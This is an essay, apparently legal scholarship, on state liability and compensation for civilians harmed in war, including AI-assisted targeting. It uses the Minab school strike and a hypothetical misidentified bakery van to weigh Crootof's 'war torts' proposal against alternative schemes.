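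The site had been a military facility years before, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note went into a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. These details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting.

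Central Command, which ran the operation, used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform from the American company Palantir. Some of its staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. On this account, the mistake of treating a school as a barracks came from the existing records, not from Maven, and people trusted the software to catch it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought an ordinary human error was more likely than a failure of new technology, which is compatible with this account.

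Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts. The difference matters in law because staff who wrongly assumed that software would warn them may have been negligent, while officials who received a warning and went ahead may have been reckless.

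Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the Pentagon office for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, NPR (2026) reported, and fired many military lawyers. Oona Hathaway told NPR that civilian protection had lost priority "at every level". ProPublica reported that Wes Bryant, a senior adviser in the civilian-protection programme, lost his job in the cuts. A fully staffed office might have caught the old entry, but no public evidence proves that it would have.

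### Who has admitted what

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by 凤凰网. By late September the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress said that the general in charge submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April and that Central Command had held it since, the broadcaster KEYT reported.

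The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the Guard compound. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. It is not legally binding, but prosecutors could eventually use its findings.

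Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the mission as concluding that the United States intentionally targeted a school. That wording is easy to misread, because someone can aim a missile at a building while believing it is a barracks. The reported Pentagon findings suggest this happened. The fact that the point of impact was intended rules out a guidance failure, but it does not show that anybody knew children were inside.

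### A breach or a gap?

On the reported facts, Minab looks mainly like a breach of the duty to verify targets, since the evidence was visible in commercial images and recorded in an American computer system. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) drew that conclusion in March from the use of outdated intelligence alone. Lawyers who excuse honest and reasonable mistakes need not excuse this one, because a mistake that the attacker's own records contradict is hard to call reasonable. The use of Maven does not prevent attributing the strike to the United States, because on Boutin's analysis the decision to rely on the software without establishing what it checked is itself American conduct. The United States would then owe full reparation, even if nobody involved knew that the building was a school.

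The war crime is harder to establish. A prosecutor would generally have to show that some individual was at least reckless, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. If CNN's sources are right, the relevant evidence would show who saw the warnings and who decided to disregard them. If staff merely assumed that Maven would flag any problem, the state may have committed a breach without any individual being guilty of a crime. Crootof designed war torts in 2016 for that situation.

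Minab also fits Crootof's account of how accidents happen. In a passage that Bo quotes from her longer 2022 article, she lists faulty proportionality assessments and equipment, user, data and communication errors, and says that they compound one another. At Minab, the target entry was out of date, the correction was in an unconnected system, and the users trusted software to reconcile the two.

But the strike is a poor example of what Crootof calls the actual gap. It would be a better one if the missiles had been aimed at the Guard compound, after every feasible check, and one had malfunctioned and hit the school. The same children would be dead, and the United States could argue that it had broken no rule and owed their families nothing. The UN mission rejected the stray-missile explanation based on the evidence, so the families' legal position depends on a finding about where the missile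 was aimed.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, although it still cannot correct the main databases. These changes could affect what the law requires, as well as the error rate. The duty to verify targets covers every feasible check, and a check that takes a computer seconds is hard to dismiss as impractical. AI could therefore turn some accidents that would once have been lawful into breaches. That would narrow Crootof's gap, even as a larger number of targets widens it.

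The UN experts called for reparations for Minab. The families appear to have a good claim under existing law, but the International Court of Justice could hear a case only with American consent, and the State Department does not consider the experts' findings credible.

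## Making states pay for lawful harm

The families in Minab probably have a claim but no court to bring it in, while the families of civilians killed lawfully have no claim. Crootof designed war torts to deal with both problems.

In her 2022 article of that name, Crootof proposes an international regime under which states would pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whether or not those acts are lawful. Unlike her 2016 proposal, it covers any weapon, so it applies whether a drone or a soldier chose the target.

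The proposal is modelled on domestic law, where criminal law punishes offenders and tort law compensates people who are harmed. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may go to prison and also owe the family damages. A quarry that blasts rock with a valid permit may have to pay its neighbours for broken windows, even though nobody there has committed an offence.

For Crootof, the regime's main aims are to compensate victims and to give states a reason to reduce civilian harm. Her reasons for making the state pay rather than the soldier are mostly the practical ones she gave in 2016. She adds that a state can spread the cost, as Abraham notes in *Frameworks for Accountability*, a 2023 article on tort law and war.

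Liability is less certain to achieve the second aim, making states more careful. According to Abraham, Crootof herself expects the effect to be indirect. A company that pays for an accident loses profit, but a defence ministry pays with tax money, and the officer who approved the strike may never learn what it paid. The sums can also be small. Britain paid about £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £5,000. Liability could more plausibly make states careful by giving them better information. Somebody has to record each claim, so a ministry could see if forty of the claims it paid arose from the same targeting software.

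### Paying for what the law allows

Crootof defends liability for lawful acts by pointing out that domestic law already imposes it. Keeping a dog, building a reservoir and putting on a fireworks show are legal, but people who do these things may still have to pay for any damage that results.

Abraham thinks the analogy fails. The dog's owner pays because the bite wrongs the victim, not because owning a dog is suspect. The harms people must put up with in peacetime are minor, like a bumped shoulder in a busy station, whereas in war people are authorised to injure others without their consent. He argues that if a proportionate strike is permissible under IHL and is also a wrong that the state must repair, the law contradicts itself.

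That follows only if a duty to pay implies a wrong, and domestic law sometimes requires payment without one. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court thought this was prudent but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, since he had saved his ship at someone else's expense. But in 1952 the US Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the army had destroyed during the war to keep them from the Japanese. Courts have often been more lenient when the state destroys property in a public emergency than when a private owner does so to save his own. Precedent doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that an act can be legally justified and still require compensation without contradiction.

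A related worry is that states would lose a reason to obey the law if they paid the same amount whether or not they had broken it. Crootof has suggested two complementary systems, an adversarial one based on fault and an administrative one that pays without a finding of fault. Abraham accepts this. A tribunal could then condemn a breach and perhaps award more for it, while a claims office could pay for lawful harm without condemning anybody. Much of their disagreement is about whether the administrative system should be called tort law.

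Abraham's own alternative, in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs* (2019), is narrower. It would let civilians sue in domestic courts, with compliance with IHL as a defence. This keeps lawful and unlawful harm apart, but gives the families of people killed lawfully no new remedy. Abraham says that payments outside tort law can address a loss but don't correct a wrong. A widow who needs an income may care more about the loss, but a payment won't satisfy one who wants a court to say what happened.

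### One claim, from the strike to the award

The 2022 article left most of the institutional design open. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), Crootof describes the options, with the overall aim of making victims more likely to get compensation.

An AI decision-support system matches a baker's van to one that carried rockets the day before. An officer checks the match against live video and other intelligence, finds nothing wrong and approves a strike. The missile kills the baker, wounds his daughter and burns down the bakery. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the law excuses reasonable mistakes, the state has broken no rule.

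Crootof considers several places where victims could file claims, including international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and hybrids of these. A tribunal can publicly rule against a state, but the process is slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 and was not awarded compensation until 2022. A victims' fund could pay sooner, but if donors financed it, the attacking state would face no pressure. Domestic courts already exist, but Abraham notes that foreign states can usually plead immunity there and that a further exception protects combat activities.

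A claims commission seems best suited to small claims that resemble thousands of others. The UN commission for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants. It accepted losses from military operations by either side, so a person whose house was destroyed by a coalition bomb could claim even if the bombing was lawful. But Iraq, not the coalition, paid for such losses, because Iraq had started an unlawful war. Crootof objects that one-off bodies like this help only particular, politically popular groups of victims. She wants something permanent that is open to all victims.

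The baker's widow and daughter could claim in their own names, or their government could claim for them. Abraham notes that the 2022 article left this open, and that without a rule, politics would determine whether anyone pursued the claim and who got the money. If the baker's government was an ally of the attacker, it might never file. Yet Abraham also thinks that the right to reparation under international law should stay with states. The obvious defendant is the state that fired the missile, but an ally may have supplied the intelligence or run the software. If a rule let the family collect from either state and left the allies to divide the cost, the family would not have to investigate each state's role, which they could not do.

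Making states pay for lawful harm requires deciding which harms qualify. Deaths, wounds and damage to a bakery are clear cases. Harder cases include a neighbour's child who no longer sleeps and a café that closed because the street was blocked. A low threshold would make nearly everyone in a bombed city eligible, while a high one would exclude people with serious psychological injuries.

A state could be held to strict liability, which favours claimants, or to a duty of reasonable care, which favours states. Under a reasonable-care rule, the family would have to prove from records the state keeps secret that it had tested or checked the software badly, and on the facts assumed here they would lose. Under strict liability, they would not have to show whether the software matched the van because of its training data, an old photograph or a tired analyst. Strict liability is therefore the part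 of the remedy that best addresses the difficulties AI creates.

**Causation.** The family must still connect the missile to the state. This may be impossible in a city that two armies are shelling, and critics of compensation can fairly ask why a state should pay for what may have been its enemy's shell. The Congo judgment shows how far a court can relax this requirement, and how arbitrary the resulting awards can look. As Abraham describes it, the court normally requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, but it treated the rule as flexible. It put most of the burden of proof on the occupier in occupied territory. For mass injuries, it could award a global sum without proof of each one. It ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in all, but didn't explain how it had calculated the amounts, which one of its own judges described as "snatched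 from thin air".

Iraq's 2009 national compensation law relaxes the causation requirement further. Claimants must show their harm and its connection to the conflict, but not who caused it. The scheme had processed about 185,000 claims by 2016. Claimants don't need to identify who harmed them because a single government pays for everything. An international regime that charges particular states needs a better way to link the harm to a state. The simplest way is probably to put the burden of proof on the party with the records. Once the family has shown that an airstrike hit the bakery, a state known to have been bombing the area would have to produce its strike logs or pay.

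Crootof considers both substantive and procedural defences. The state might argue that the baker really was carrying rockets, or that the claim came too late. The first argument, if true, could defeat a claim for the baker's death but shouldn't defeat one for his daughter's injuries, which would then be incidental harm. A claim also shouldn't fail just because the enemy had stored weapons nearby, unless the family had some say in that.

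An award might cover the daughter's medical care, the bakery and the income the baker would have earned. Tort law usually measures damages by lost income, but this is a poor deterrent in war because states would pay less for killing poor people. A fixed minimum payment for each death would partly correct this. The family might also want an apology or an explanation of what went wrong, which a strict-liability claim alone would not produce.

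### What states pay now

Many people find it distasteful to put a price on a civilian's life, and existing practice is not reassuring. A US government purchase order from Afghanistan, dated June 2005, lists "Death of Wife", quantity one, at a unit price of $2,500. But domestic courts routinely value lost lives, and there is currently no legal right to compensation for a lawful death in war. The more serious danger is that states will use payments to silence victims. Victims of American air strikes in Yemen had to give up future claims before they could receive condolence payments. A war torts regime could forbid such waivers, and paying would not make a disproportionate attack lawful or protect anyone from prosecution.

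American claims law partly resembles Crootof's idea. According to *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, it pays foreign civilians on the basis of causation, not negligence, but excludes claims arising from combat activities, which are the cases war torts are meant to cover. If an army lorry backs into a bakery in peacetime traffic, the baker can claim without proving that the driver was careless, but if a missile hits the bakery, he can only hope for a condolence payment.

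Those payments depend on political attention. *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* cites news reports that the Pentagon promised money to the victims' families after the Kunduz hospital bombing and later said that the attack was not a war crime. The article also says that direct presidential apologies are for exceptional cases. For less famous victims, payments had nearly stopped before the Trump administration cut the civilian-protection programme. The United States made no condolence payments in 2020 or 2022 and only one in 2021, although Congress had authorised money for them every year.

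Israel has relied more on its courts. Palestinians can in principle sue the state for damages, but a 1952 statute exempts combat activity, and the Knesset has since widened the exemption. In a 2004 case over the death of a young boy, a Haifa court called such deaths a terrible tragedy but held that "this does not justify imposing liability on the State and on the soldiers". Israel also makes discretionary payments, as Canada and the United States do. Israel and the United States reached similar results by different routes, since both exclude combat from their general systems for injuries their forces cause.

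The Netherlands has gone further toward paying for lawful harm. In 2007 its air force bombed a housing compound during the battle of Chora, in Afghanistan, and killed at least eighteen civilians. The government made voluntary payments. In 2022 a court in The Hague also ordered compensation, because the state could not adequately show that the compound was a military target. Placing the burden of proof on the state helped the survivors a great deal, but the court still had to find a violation before ordering compensation.

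The 2015 bombing of Hawija, in northern Iraq, shows what can happen when states are not required to pay for lawful harm. Dutch jets hit a genuine target, an Islamic State bomb factory, and a secondary explosion helped devastate the surrounding neighbourhood. At least 85 civilians died. The Dutch government eventually gave €4.4 million for reconstruction through international organisations, but survivors were still going to court for individual compensation a decade later.

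### Other ways to close the gap

Yaël Ronen examined liability for incidental harm well before the 2022 essay, in a 2009 article titled *Avoid or compensate?*. Ronen considers a "quasi-strict" rule under which states would owe compensation for losses from lawful attacks, and warns that such a rule would probably disrupt the existing balance of the law of armed conflict.

Under a war torts regime, a state that fights from the air would pay for most of the damage, while an armed group with no treasury would pay for almost none of the damage it causes. A defender could also increase what the attacker owes by moving rockets into apartment blocks. Making defenders share the liability would help only when they are states with assets. This is the most difficult objection to war torts, because the liability meant to make attackers careful also rewards their enemies for hiding among civilians. But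 an armed group that hides in apartment blocks already gains protection from attack and a propaganda victory when civilians die, so adding a few thousand dollars per victim to the attacker's costs seems unlikely to change the group's plans much. Payments that small may not change the attacker's plans much either, in which case the argument for paying rests mainly on what it does for victims.

Donilon, Hathaway and Squires accept that emphasis in their 2026 proposal. They want states to provide "war hazards compensation" to any civilian their military operations harm, modeled on an existing U.S. scheme for military contractors, the *War Hazards Compensation Act* (1942). The text published by the U.S. Department of Labor covers injuries that result from a "war-risk hazard", whether or not the person was working at the time. Claimants don't have to show that the attack was illegal. A contractor's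 employee wounded on a day off in Baghdad could therefore have had a statutory claim, but a passer-by wounded by the same explosion would not.

The contractor's claim comes from a job that benefited the employer, while the passer-by made no such bargain. That is a reason to doubt that workers' compensation is the right legal category, but hardly a reason to think the passer-by deserves less. The scheme also has a practical advantage over war torts, since one country can adopt it by passing a statute. But the same country can repeal it, and its enemies need not do anything similar.

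Some lawyers would reinterpret the existing rules rather than seek new legislation. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. They argue that this duty continues after an attack, so a state should record the harm and, where feasible, redress it, even if the attack was lawful. They present this as due diligence, which several other areas of law require of people who create serious risks, but they do not call a failure to pay a specific violation.

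The moral point is sound, but the text gives it limited support. Compensating a family after an attack does not obviously count as sparing them from it. The Protocol also covers compensation separately in Article 91, which requires a violation. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, criticises the treaty provisions for this limit. The rereading may be more useful as a standard for military manuals and agreements among allies. A family could enforce it only if a court were willing to adopt it.

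### Will states agree?

The war torts Crootof proposes would let states pay without admitting guilt. Condolence payments already let them do that, and also let them choose whom to pay and how much. Because war torts would remove that choice, states would need some other reason to accept them, such as pressure from their own courts or from allies who want common rules.

Recent diplomacy is discouraging. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, met in Geneva for a review conference. Most of them wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker over the last two days. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and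 non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the final Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were removed by half past three. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules (NPR, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

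Redress for lawful harm was not what stopped them. The expert group's working draft provided for investigation and redress only for violations of IHL, so the baker's family would have received nothing. In September the group adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered-down. If Russia would not agree to "negotiate" over the weapons themselves, it is hard to imagine it accepting a treaty that would make it pay for lawful attacks with any weapon.

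Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did over cluster munitions. The resulting 2008 treaty requires help for victims whether or not the attack was lawful, which is some precedent for Crootof's proposal. But it places that duty on the state where the victims live and only encourages past users of the weapons to contribute. Russia and the United States have not joined.

National schemes are a more likely starting point than an international tribunal. The Dutch government apologised for Hawija in April 2025 and adopted a policy for future operations that includes an online portal where harmed civilians can ask for redress. Its defence ministry has also shown interest in common compensation standards for coalitions. The portal falls far short of a tribunal and doesn't entitle civilians to redress, but it would give people like the baker's widow somewhere to send a claim.
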